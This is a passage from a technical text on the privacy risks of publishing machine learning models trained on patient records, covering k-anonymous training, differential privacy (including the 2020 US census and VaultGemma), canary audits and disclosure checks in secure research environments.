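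Deleting some people's records can also expose others who did not ask for deletion. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker who can choose which other records a developer deletes could pick the ones that hide a particular target. In one of their examples, removing ten chosen photographs raised the attack's accuracy on another photograph from 66% to 81%.

Hospitals face the same problem while training a model together. In federated learning, each participant keeps its data and sends only updates to a shared model. Brännvall and colleagues explain that if only two take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. They report that the Swedish data protection authority examined such a project between two healthcare providers and could not rule out that each would gain access to the other's personal data.

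Agencies deal with differencing in tables by comparing releases or by rounding until small changes disappear. Only comparing releases carries over to models. A developer can treat each version as a new release and publish fewer versions. A good test result for one version is weak evidence about the next because of the onion effect, in which a record's exposure depends on which other records are in the data.

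### Training on anonymised data

The remaining rule applies to the training data instead of the model. If an agency makes the data k-anonymous and trains only on the result, the model can't reveal more about individuals than the anonymised file does, because anyone who had the file could have trained the same model. This argument holds for any kind of model and any attack, including future ones.

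In the 3-anonymous version of the register, the three women from South have no birth year and are listed with breast cancer, bowel cancer and leukaemia. Even a network that memorised this file perfectly could not distinguish Vera's row from the other two, so the best-fitting probability that she has leukaemia is one third. The same network trained on the raw register could predict her leukaemia with near certainty.

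A model trained on a protected file has the file's weaknesses as well as its protection. All three men from North have lung cancer in the file, so the model still reveals Karl's diagnosis. Combining two models trained on different k-anonymous versions of the file can reveal Ingrid's diagnosis, just as combining the versions themselves can. If an agency removes only names and other direct identifiers, the model can't output the names, but it can still memorise a dated list of hospital visits that fits only one person.

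The other drawback is lower accuracy. Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models*, report that earlier attempts to train on k-anonymous data gave very poor results, so hardly anyone did it. To reduce the loss, they trained a first model on the raw data, then trained a decision tree to imitate its predictions, with at least k patients in each leaf. They gave all patients in a leaf the same quasi-identifier values and trained the final model on the resulting data. This method groups patients for whom the first model makes similar predictions, so giving them the same values reduces accuracy less.

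In tests on census and loan data, the resulting models were about as accurate as models trained with differential privacy that resisted attacks equally well, and sometimes slightly more accurate. These tests predate LiRA and other stronger attacks. To keep the data in its usual format, the method gives everyone in a group the values of one real member. The women from South might then all have the birth year 1957, which is the true birth year of one of them. The file is k-anonymous, but it contains three copies of a real patient's details, which makes those details easier to extract.

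The method works only for structured data, which rules out clinical notes, and Goldsteen and colleagues say it works poorly on data with very many attributes or highly unique records. These limits exclude many of the models that health researchers most want to train. Because dated medical histories are nearly always unique, k-anonymizing a dataset like Delphi-2M's would remove most of what the model learns from.

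Brännvall and colleagues examine a more common situation, in which data is anonymous only for certain people. Researchers in a secure environment may work with records that they cannot link to anyone, because they have no names and can't bring in other data. A model trained there reveals nothing new to a recipient who knows and can do no more than the researchers. The team attach four conditions to this argument:

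1. It has to cover effort. A trained model can make an inference cheap that would have taken skill and computing power inside, so the researchers must be as free to use the model as the recipient is.
2. It has to hold for as long as the recipient has the model. The recipient may learn more later, and nobody can withdraw weights that have left.
3. Everything the recipient knows and can do must also be available inside. Having less overall is not enough, since a recipient with a smaller computer may know a patient personally.
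4. The data must be anonymous when taken together with everything else that went into the model. This includes other datasets and any pre-trained model, which may have memorised personal data of its own.

Published weights go to everyone, including the patients' neighbours and the hospital that holds the names. The argument for anonymising the training data first therefore works only if the data would be anonymous to everyone, in which case the agency could publish the data itself. Anonymising first does not help when a model has to be trained on detailed records because no publishable version is good enough.

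The table sets out what remains of each rule when an agency publishes the weights.

| Rule for tables or records | Counterpart for a model | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cell count | Minimum leaf size in a single tree | The guarantee, with the same gaps as in a table |
| Minimum cell count | Minimum leaf size in a forest | The habit |
| Minimum cell count | Examples per class in a neural network | The habit, with no safe threshold |
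| Degrees of freedom | Number of records minus number of weights | The habit, as a reason to reject a model but not to approve it |
| No raw records | No models that store training records | The guarantee for exact copies, but not for memorised records |
| Suppressing outliers | Removing the most exposed records | Neither |
| Rounding | Coarser answers or labels only | Neither |
| Checks against differencing | Comparing versions before release | The habit |
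| k-anonymity | Training on k-anonymous data | The guarantee, with its failures and a loss of accuracy |

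## Differential privacy for tables and for weights

Most rules for tables and records set a condition on the released data, such as how many patients a cell covers or how many rows look alike, but model weights contain nothing comparable to count. Differential privacy sets a condition on the process that produces the release, so it applies in the same way to a table and to 50 million weights.

### The definition

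Let D be the twelve-patient register and D′ the same register without Vera's record. M is the process that turns a register into a release, and it has to involve chance. The standard condition, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) states it, is that M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's data and any set A of possible releases,

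Pr[M(D) is in A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in A] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no release can be more than e (about 2.718) times as likely with Vera's record as without it. The condition also holds with D and D′ exchanged, so her record cannot make any release less likely by more than the same factor. If ε were also 0, removing any one person would not change the probability of any release, so the release could not depend on the data.

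The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes the guarantee of differential privacy as relative. It limits how much more an outsider can learn because one person's data was included, but not how much the outsider can learn in total. A differentially private study can still show that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer can still use that finding to raise a smoker's premiums.

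The second parameter, δ, allows for rare failures. A process that published each patient's full record with probability δ, and otherwise nothing, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With 10,000 patients and δ = 1/10,000, it would expose one patient on average. Developers therefore choose a δ far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

The inequality does not depend on who the attacker is or what they know, so it holds against a neighbour, an insurer or someone who has everybody else's records, and against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The same limit applies to the result of anything a recipient does with the weights, such as fine-tuning them or solving for the training records, because that result depends on Vera's record only through the weights. Since the inequality has to hold for every pair of datasets, the limit for one patient stays the same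 when other patients withdraw, despite the onion effect.

### A noisy count

Suppose the agency wants to publish the number of women in South with leukaemia, which is 1 with Vera and 0 without her. It draws a random whole number and adds it to the count. The chance of drawing a particular number shrinks by a factor of e^ε with each step away from zero. For ε = 1, the chance is 46% for 0 and 17% each for +1 and −1.

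| Published count | Chance with Vera | Chance without Vera |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or less | 9.9% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 1 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 2 or more | 26.9% | 9.9% |

In every row, the larger chance is 2.7 times the smaller one. A neighbour who sees a 1 has weak evidence that there is a leukaemia patient, and no published number could give stronger evidence.

Each patient appears in only one of the 16 inner cells of the table of counts, so the agency can add a separate random number to each cell and ε is still 1 for the whole table. It can then turn negative counts into zeros and add up the cells to get the totals without raising ε, because these steps use only the noisy counts. Karl's colleague learned his diagnosis from three cells that were certain to be zero. With the noise added, the true count in each cell is uncertain.

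The noise is equally large for small and large counts. About 97% of the random numbers lie between −3 and 3. Noise of that size makes a table of twelve patients useless but hardly matters for a national count of 3,000.

### Training with noise

Adding noise to a finished neural network is harder, because nobody knows how far one patient's record can shift its weights. Developers therefore limit each record's influence during training. The usual method is called DP-SGD, and it changes the small steps of ordinary training as follows:

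1. Draw a random batch, in which each record has the same small chance of being included.
2. Calculate each record's gradient, or push on the weights, separately.
3. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number in the sum. The noise follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
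5. Divide by the expected batch size and shift the weights accordingly.
6. Update the running total of ε and δ, and stop before it exceeds the limit.

Suppose C and σ are both 1. Karl's gradient has length 0.5, because his diagnosis was close to the model's prediction, and Vera's has length 8. Clipping leaves Karl's gradient as it is and shrinks Vera's to length 1. Her record can now change the sum by at most 1, which is about as much as the noise does. If the gradients of hundreds of lung cancer patients point in the same direction, their sum is far larger than the noise. The model can therefore learn what many patients have in common, while the noise hides what only one of them contributes.

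### How much an attacker can still learn

The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. An attacker has some rule for deciding when to flag Vera as a member. Let A be the set of all releases that would lead the attacker to flag her. If her record was in the data, the chance of a flag is Pr[M(D) is in A], which is the true positive rate. If it was not, the chance is Pr[M(D′) is in A], the false positive rate. Therefore

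true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The same factor limits how far a release can raise someone's odds that Vera was in the data. With a δ too small to matter, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | A 1% suspicion rises to at most | A 50% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 6.9% | 88% |
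| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no useful limit | 97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the formula gives a maximum true positive rate of 298%, which is no limit because a rate cannot exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the releases that do not lead to a flag gives a second limit of 99.97%, which barely restricts the attack. In the earlier likelihood ratio example, the published model was 340 times as likely with Vera's record as without it. A ratio that high requires an ε of at least 5.8, so training with ε = 1 would almost never produce it.

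### Several releases and several records

Suppose the agency publishes two noisy tables about the same patients, each with ε = 1 and independent noise. The chance of a particular pair of tables is the product of the two chances, so Vera's record can change it by a factor of up to e × e, which corresponds to ε = 2. In general, the ε and δ values of separate releases add up. If the agency published the leukaemia count 100 times with fresh noise and ε = 1 each time, the total would be ε = 100, and a reader could average away most of the noise.

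For thousands of training steps, the plain sum is much too pessimistic because the random errors of different steps partly cancel. Better accounting methods show that the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The same accounting can cover a table, a model and next year's version of that model. Ordinary disclosure rules have no running total, which is why two acceptable releases could together reveal Otto's diagnosis, and two others Ingrid's. Someone has to keep this total and include any trial models trained on the same patients to find good settings.

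The unit of privacy is what a guarantee protects. The definition above protects all of one person's data, but developers often protect only a single record or a stretch of text. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* distinguishes patient-level protection, which covers all of a patient's records, from institution-level protection, which covers a whole hospital's participation and usually reduces accuracy more.

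Suppose a hospital trains a model on letters, protects each letter with ε = 1, and has fifty letters about one patient. Removing her means removing all fifty, so the guarantee for her is only ε = 50, which is useless. The hospital can avoid this by calculating one gradient per patient from all of that patient's letters and clipping it. This reduces accuracy more than protecting each letter does, because the noise has to mask a whole patient's contribution and there are fewer patients than letters to average over.

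### The 2020 US census

After the US Census Bureau reconstructed individual records from its 2010 tables, it protected the 2020 census with differential privacy. Its system, TopDown, adds random noise to the counts for every area, from states down to blocks. It then adjusts the results so that no count is negative and block counts add up to county totals. State population totals stay exact, so the noise does not protect them.

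The Bureau raised ε several times before publication. Its first four test datasets used 4.0 for data on people and 0.5 for data on housing, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). Users complained of distorted counts in small areas and for racial and ethnic groups, according to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*. The Bureau then aimed to keep the share of the largest racial or ethnic group within 5 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time in places with at least 500 people. It raised the total ε to 12.2 in April 2021 and finally to 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data on people (Census Bureau, 2021). By the formula above, an ε of 19.61 allows a release to be about 330 million times as likely with a person's data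 as without it.

The Census Bureau considers the resulting errors small. In a city of 2,500 people, the noise changes the population by between −5 and +6 in 90% of cases, according to its *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2022). For counties, the range is about four people either way. Missed people, double counting and mistaken answers can shift a county's count by more than 200 people.

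*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023), the first independent test, found that TopDown was about as accurate as the household swapping the Bureau had used before. Errors were larger for Hispanic and multiracial people under both methods, and in small places they could be large relative to the population. This is only partly reassuring for health statistics, which often concern small places and groups.

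Some of the dispute is about errors that users had not noticed before. The Bureau kept the details of swapping secret, so most users treated the published figures as exact, as *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) points out. They could no longer do so once the Bureau made the TopDown algorithm public. But some of the complaints were about a real change, because TopDown alters each block's total population and swapping did not.

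In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbade the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to add noise to any statistical product, which rules out differential privacy for their future statistics. The agencies must prefer coarser figures, such as rounded counts and broader groups, and may suppress values only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the order also bans swapping and synthetic data but does not affect products already published. Test data for the 2030 census are due in mid-2027.

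Brookings' *What's the noise?* explains that the order's supporters see rounding and grouping as more transparent and easier to understand, while critics expect agencies to publish less detail to keep people's answers confidential. In August the Bureau indefinitely postponed the 2025 results of its largest household survey, and The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blames the order. The order does not apply to health agencies or to models. Its preferred methods are those of the English hospital rule, under which nobody can calculate how much a whole series of tables reveals.

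### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in 2025 as the largest language model with published weights that had been trained with differential privacy from the start. It has 1 billion weights and was trained on the same data as the older Gemma 2 models, 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports 100,000 training steps, about 518,000 text sequences per step and a noise multiplier of 0.61. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If training drew on all 13 trillion tokens, each sequence had about a one in 25,000 chance of being used in a given step. Because an observer can't tell which steps, if any, used a given sequence, fairly little noise is enough.

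The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. A document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. For a text that appears in seven sequences, the limit is ε = 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million. The guarantee therefore provides little assurance for a person mentioned on many web pages.

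Privacy came at a considerable cost in ability. On three standard tests, the percentages were:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that models trained privately today are about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 is newer and was trained differently, so privacy probably does not account for the whole gap.

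Google also ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training excerpts. It found no exact matches and no near matches (text that differed by 10% or less). The earlier Gemma models, all trained without differential privacy, had each reproduced some of their training text.

Many developers take an ordinary pre-trained model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* warns that this protects only the fine-tuning data. A hospital that fine-tuned a public model this way would protect its own letters, but its published weights could still reveal personal data from pre-training.

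### Chest X-rays

The cost for medical images depends mainly on what the model has learned before private training begins. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained classifiers to find five conditions on chest X-rays from five hospital datasets, starting from different models. These are the average AUCs:

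| Starting point | No privacy | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 |
| Everyday photographs with labels | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| Everyday photographs without labels | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Other patients' chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| Other patients' chest X-rays, with private pre-training | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |

A model pretrained on chest X-rays has less to learn from the noisy training steps and loses only about 0.05 at the strictest setting. But in the fourth row, the patients whose X-rays were used for pretraining, from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC, have no protection. The training in the last row protects them too, and still gives better results under privacy than any model pretrained on photographs. The team clipped the gradient of each X-ray rather than each patient, so patients with several X-rays have weaker protection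 than the stated ε.

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, found that chest X-ray and CT classifiers tolerated noise well, while models for tissue samples, skin images and speech recordings lost more accuracy, mostly because their datasets were smaller or more varied. The review found little work on genetic data or on predicting survival, so there is less evidence about registers than about images.

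### Why small groups lose most

For someone like Vera, the loss follows from the definition of differential privacy. With ε = 1, the chance of training a model that predicts leukaemia for a woman like her is at most 2.7 times what it would be without her record. If that chance was close to zero, adding her record keeps it close to zero. A better training method can't change this, because a model that learned the diagnosis from her record alone would reveal it.

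The guarantee is weaker for larger groups. Removing fifty patients with the same rare disease may change the chances by a factor of up to e⁵⁰, so the guarantee does not prevent a model from learning about them. Privately trained models often fail to learn about such groups anyway. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that private training preserved accuracy for majority groups but reduced it to almost zero for some small ones, because the noise was larger than the weak signal from their few records. Clipping makes this worse because unusual records tend to have the longest gradients, which are shortened the most.

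An overall accuracy figure does not show this, so *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* recommends publishing results for each hospital and subgroup together with the privacy parameters. Tayebi Arasteh's team compared groups by sex and age, and found that pretraining on chest X-rays gave the best results for the worst-performing group under differential privacy. But these groups are large, so the result does not show how the models would do on a rare disease.

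### The dispute over large values of ε

Many disclosure-control researchers think that machine learning developers claim differential privacy without providing its guarantees. In 2022 Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and two colleagues reviewed the field and concluded that developers had protected accuracy by choosing an ε too large to guarantee anything. They argued that this left only ordinary noise, whose effect would have to be tested by experiment. Domingo-Ferrer has since written that meaningful values of ε can cause two-digit drops in accuracy, and that such losses may be unnecessary because attacks are weaker than people assume.

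The field's use of the word "moderate" supports the first part of this criticism. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite a review of 74 medical studies in which models remained clinically useful at "moderate" values near ε = 10. At ε = 10, the guarantee allows an attacker to flag members up to about 22,000 times as often as outsiders. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said which values of ε are small enough.

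The usual defence of a loose bound is that it describes the worst case. The accounting for private training assumes an attacker who knows every other record and sees the noisy weights after every step. Someone who downloads a finished model has much less information, so Brännvall and colleagues expect actual leakage in realistic conditions to be well below a loose limit. In the census, for example, an ε of 19.61 guarantees almost nothing to any one person, but in the Bureau's test on the 2010 data, the new system reduced the reconstruction attack's success rate to about that of proportional guessing.

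There is also evidence that noise at a large ε works better than the alternatives. The 2022 review found that standard remedies for overfitting balanced accuracy and privacy better than private training. But Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr later measured how well several such informal defences protected the most exposed records, and none matched well-tuned private training, even when ε was too large to guarantee any protection.

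I would separate two questions that both sides tend to combine.

Noise at ε = 8 may well be the best practical defence, but the agency then relies on attack tests, and the weights will still be public when attacks improve. Only a small ε gives protection that does not depend on future attacks. In the chest X-ray experiments, moving to a small ε also reduced performance only slightly once training was already private. With the best starting point, AUC fell by 0.041 from no privacy to ε ≤ 9, and by only another 0.009 from there to ε ≤ 1.

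### Auditing with canaries

The mathematical proof covers the method, but the program may contain mistakes. It might clip the average of a batch instead of each record, for example, and the model would still seem to work. Auditors look for such mistakes by turning the limit on membership inference around:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

If an attack finds 30% of the canaries that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those that were not, ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A developer who claimed ε = 2 has made a mistake, unless the attack's result was due to chance.

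Measuring these rates for one canary takes hundreds of models, some trained with it and some without. In 2023 Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed that a single training run can be enough. The auditor creates many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor uses the model to guess each coin flip and may skip the uncertain ones. Each canary starts with a 50% chance of being in the data, so with ε = 1 the auditor can expect to be right at most 73% of the time, as in the table of limits above.

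Suppose the auditor guesses whether each of 100 canaries was in the training data and gets 90 right. That corresponds to ε = ln(90/10), or about 2.2. At the usual 95% confidence level, ε is at least about 1.6, so a claim of ε = 1 would be wrong. But even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least about 3.5. An audit of this size therefore can't distinguish a model with ε = 4 from one with no protection.

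A low result proves even less. Stibbe and colleagues trained their hospital model without differential privacy, yet an attacker could guess the patients' random labels correctly only 58% of the time, even in the clearest cases. The same calculation gives an ε of at least 0.3 for the labels. That looks like excellent protection, but the model has no privacy guarantee. Their overtrained model of 1,000 patients, which was right for at least 979 of them, gives an ε of about 3.8 before allowing for chance.

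An audit also tests only the kind of canary the auditor inserts. If each canary is a single letter, the audit does not show how exposed a patient with fifty letters is. Domingo-Ferrer's objection that canaries are outliers matters less here, because the guarantee has to hold for the most unusual patient too. Brännvall and colleagues point out that a weak audit can miss a faulty program, so they want auditors to validate their methods first. An auditor could do this by switching off the clipping and checking whether the audit finds the fault.

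## Testing a model before it leaves a secure environment

Few models trained on patient records have a differential privacy guarantee strict enough to show that their weights are safe to release. For the rest, the decision has to rest on other evidence, which is best collected where the training data is still held. In health research, that is often a secure environment, a computing platform where approved researchers analyse sensitive data that cannot leave without review. Staff on these platforms have long experience checking statistical tables before release.

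### How staff check a table

Many secure environments organise their controls under five headings, known as the Five Safes. In the version that DARE UK uses, they are:

- **Safe projects:** data owners approve the research, which has to benefit the public.
- **Safe people:** researchers complete training and get authorisation.
- **Safe data:** researchers see de-identified records, and only the variables they need.
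- **Safe settings:** the platform prevents unauthorised use, for example by having no internet access.
- **Safe outputs:** staff check every result before it leaves.

A researcher may see all twelve rows of the cancer register, including Vera's, because the other controls make the data hard to misuse. Those controls don't cover a published table, which her neighbour can also read, so the output check has to be enough by itself.

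Checkers use rules of thumb, such as a minimum of ten patients behind a count. According to Brännvall and colleagues, a practitioners' handbook calls for trained checkers, independent of the analyst, to apply these rules with judgement. For example, a checker would pass a zero for women with prostate cancer but question the zeros that reveal Karl's diagnosis. Ritchie and colleagues admit that the guidance has never defined disclosure precisely and is of the "we know it when we see it" kind, which is workable for a table because the checker can see it.

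### Why nobody can check weights by eye

A checker reading Delphi-2M's 2.2 million weights at one per second would need 25 days and would learn nothing about any patient, because no weight corresponds to a single patient. Most model files are also in a binary format that only programs can read. Ritchie and colleagues show the file of a simple linear regression on four observations, which contains all four. A careful checker could find the data in the readable version, but in the binary version it is hidden among meaningless characters.

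DARE UK distinguishes three threats. A careless researcher may save patient records in the model file without knowing it, a dishonest one may hide them there, and an outsider may attack the model after its release. A program that searches the file can catch records saved by accident and sometimes those hidden on purpose. An outsider's attack depends on how the model behaves, so staff have to test for it by attacking the model themselves.

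Checkers then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there is no agreed standard. Ritchie and colleagues describe a difference in professional culture: computer scientists count how often an attacker is right and wrong, while disclosure staff don't want anyone even to believe that they have found a person, because a false match can also damage public trust. It is also unclear how to judge decision trees. A checker would worry about a table that showed a group whose members all have the same diagnosis, but a large tree may have hundreds of leaves like this, and nobody has settled whether any one of them matters.

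Mansouri-Benssassi's team interviewed staff at 14 British and six foreign secure environments about this. None had mature procedures for checking models.

### GRAIMATTER and SACRO-ML

The GRAIMATTER project, funded by DARE UK, wrote the first detailed recommendations in 2022. Researchers and staff should agree on an approach during the project application, and before training starts, staff should set aside some of the data for testing. Before release, staff should run checks on the model, including simulated attacks, and store a copy of the software that produced it so that an auditor can reproduce the model.

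DARE UK's recommendations separate two kinds of control. Model disclosure controls make the weights safe to release. Model query controls restrict what users can ask a model whose weights may contain personal data. DARE UK does not prefer either, but it wants an external party to test any limit on queries. Its literature search found no data breach from a trained model, which DARE UK attributed to how new the use of such models was, particularly in health.

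The project considered only models trained entirely on data inside the environment, but many developers now start from a public model. The Llama 3 model that reproduced patients' names and dates from Yale hospital records was built this way. HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, the working rules of one secure environment, covers models that researchers bring in as well as those they take out.

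Some of the same researchers built SACRO-ML, a free set of tools for such checks. Before training, it compares the researcher's settings with the environment's limits, such as a minimum leaf size, and warns of risky settings. Smith and colleagues explain that this can save researchers from training a model that would fail later. SACRO-ML also detects when someone has changed a setting without retraining, which would make the model look safer than it is.

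After a model is trained, the SACRO-ML software attacks it using LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, and a "worst-case" attack that an outsider could not carry out. The worst-case attack uses a list of which records were in the training data to learn how to distinguish them from other records by the model's outputs. The aim is to estimate how well future attacks might work, since staff cannot control the weights after release.

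An attacker may also try to infer a missing value in someone's record. DARE UK illustrated this with an invented member of parliament who is publicly known to be 62, to smoke, and to have diabetes and asthma. An attacker who queried a model trained at the local hospital could find that the MP was probably overweight and had slightly high blood pressure. SACRO-ML's simulated attacker is given every value in the record except one. It queries the model with each possible value and guesses the one that makes the model clearly more confident than the others do. If there is no such value, it answers "don't know".

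A correct guess may reflect only a general pattern, so Smith and colleagues compare training records with held-out ones. For an attribute a, the attribute risk ratio is

ARR(a) = share of training records guessed correctly / share of held-out records guessed correctly

Suppose the attack guesses smoking status correctly for 150 of 1,000 training patients and 100 of 1,000 held-out patients. The ratio of the success rates is 15% divided by 10%, or 1.5, so the model leaks information about its training patients. If the attack is right for 150 patients in each group, the ratio is 1, and the model has only learned how smoking relates to disease.

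However, the ratio is also an average. If a model exposes three patients and the attack is otherwise right for 100 in each group, the ratio is 1.03. Counts of this size vary by about ten from one sample to the next, so nobody would notice the extra three. To count as right about a numerical attribute, the attack has to narrow the value to a range within 10% of the true one. That is sensible for a weight of 80 kilograms, where it means 72 to 88, but 10% of Vera's birth year is 199 years, so an agency would have to enter her age instead.

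### RELEASE-AI and Findata's form

The successor to GRAIMATTER, *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, July 2026), covers the whole life of a project. Its 28 statements are grouped into six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each statement names who is responsible, such as the researcher or the operator of the environment, and is marked "must", "should" or "could", so that operators with little money know where to begin.

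The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. A model that predicts waiting times for use inside one hospital would therefore need less scrutiny than an openly published model of HIV patients. The likelihood of an attack is harder to judge than the harm. The assessor has to guess at it, just as El Emam's team had to assume what a neighbour knows about a hospital patient. If the weights are published, the guess has to stay right for as long as anyone has a copy.

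*Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) groups models by type of output instead of by algorithm, to simplify the first decision. Staff and researchers agree on the group, which determines the rest of the procedure. For models that store records, the options are to anonymise the training data or to allow only controlled queries. For some other groups, only simulated attacks can show the risk.

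Findata, the Finnish authority for secondary use of health data, relies more on documents. Anyone who wants to take a model out has to complete a 28-question form about the model, its training data, performance, intended use and any privacy techniques. One question is whether anyone has tested the model's resistance to attacks. Findata then makes its own risk-based assessment.

Vivli, a platform for sharing clinical trial data, has a simpler rule. It lets users export only traditional models, such as lasso regressions and random forests, and only if the training data was anonymised, which goes further than removing identifiers. The anonymisation requirement provides most of the protection, since a random forest can reveal nearly all its training records.

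Brännvall and colleagues call answers on a form indirect evidence. They are easy to collect and can justify rejecting a model. For example, if a classifier is right about 95% of its training patients and 85% of new ones, a simple attack has a true positive rate 10 percentage points above its false positive rate. But a small gap in accuracy does not prove that a model is safe, because a few patients may still be exposed.

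### Setting patients aside before training

Testing a model properly requires preparation before anyone trains it. Put together, the recommendations of GRAIMATTER and Brännvall's team come to roughly this procedure:

1. Draw some patients at random, set all their records aside and never give them to the researchers.
2. Write down which attacks to run, at what false positive rate, and what result would stop the release.
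3. Train the model on the remaining patients.
4. Attack it inside the environment, using both the training patients and those set aside.
5. Report the overall result with its margin of error, and then the results for the most exposed patients.
6. Keep the training data until the assessment is complete.

The random draw matters most. Brännvall and colleagues cite a study of eight published test collections for large models, in which a program with no access to the model separated members from non-members better than the attacks under evaluation. It could do this because the two groups differed, as they did in the test of the Osler medical models. Drawing patients rather than records is also best, since a patient with a record on each side of the split would make the comparison less clear.

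Writing down the plan in advance prevents testers from selecting favorable results, since someone who tries ten attacks and several thresholds will probably find one combination that makes the model look safe. Brännvall and colleagues therefore also want whoever runs the test to be independent of the developers and of the decision to release.

The strength of the attack depends on how many reference models the tester can use and how the attack uses them. In one of Brännvall's own experiments with images, an attack with 64 reference models identified 12.9% of training records at a 1% false positive rate. With eight, it identified 9.2% if it estimated one spread for all records, but only 2.7% if it estimated a separate spread for each. A tester who ran only the last version would have concluded that the model leaked about a fifth as much as the 64-model attack showed.

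Having data similar to the training data is just as important. Another team attacked a fine-tuned language model and identified 18.9% of its training records with a reference model built from same-source data. With data that was merely similar, the share fell to 4.9%. Staff of a secure environment have an advantage over real attackers because they hold the original data. Comparing LiRA with the worst-case attack also helps. If LiRA finds far fewer members, it may have been too weak, although the worst-case attack can overstate what any outsider could do.

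Reporting on the most exposed patients takes more work. Testing one finished model shows only whether an attack flags a given patient. To estimate how exposed she is, staff have to train many models with and without her record, and the estimate is less reliable the more those models differ from the one they release. Different attacks also flag largely different people, as do repeated runs of the same attack. Without estimates for individual patients, a test report is of little use to a patient who later asks the hospital whether the model reveals her. If the hospital has deleted the training data by then, nobody can run the test again.

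### What a test can miss

Brännvall and colleagues argue that a privacy test, like any other measurement, should come with the smallest effect it can detect, any systematic error, and the uncertainty of its result.

Suppose staff test 1,000 training patients with an attack that has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the model leaks nothing, the test will still flag one patient on average. More flags are less likely:

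| Flags among 1,000 training patients | Chance of at least this many if the model leaks nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8.0% |
| 4 | 1.9% |

Statisticians usually treat a result as more than chance if it would occur less than 5% of the time without a real effect. Here that takes at least four flags. Suppose the model completely exposes three patients and the attack flags all of them. The test reaches four flags only if the attack also flags someone wrongly, which happens 63% of the time, so the model passes the other 37% of the time. With one exposed patient, it passes 92% of the time.

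The detection limit here is the smallest amount of leakage that a test has a 95% chance of finding. When the 1,000 patients are a sample from a larger training set, the number of exposed patients among them also varies by chance. The limit is then 0.67% if the attack flags every exposed patient, 1.35% if it flags half of them, and 6.8% if it flags one in ten.

Testing more patients lowers the limit. The last column applies it to a training set the size of Delphi-2M's, with 402,799 people:

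| Patients tested | Flags needed | Detection limit | Exposed people the test could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.67% | about 2,700 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.13% | about 530 |
| 100,000 | 118 | 0.036% | about 150 |

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the false positive rate were known, when in practice the tester estimates it from held-out patients. If the test flags one of 1,000 held-out patients, it must flag at least seven of the 1,000 training patients for the difference to be statistically significant, and the limit rises to 1.2%.

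A finished test instead gives an upper bound on the share of patients exposed. If it flags none of the 1,000 training patients, the result is compatible with up to 0.37% of patients being exposed, again assuming that the attack flags everyone who is. A report that states only "no leakage detected" omits this bound.

A test is biased if its results differ systematically from those of the same attack on the actual release. Testing patients who are more typical than those at risk can understate the risk, while drawing all reference datasets from one fixed pool can exaggerate it. Results are most uncertain at the low false positive rates that matter most. Measuring a rate of one in a thousand for a single patient takes on the order of a thousand models.

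### Validating the test itself

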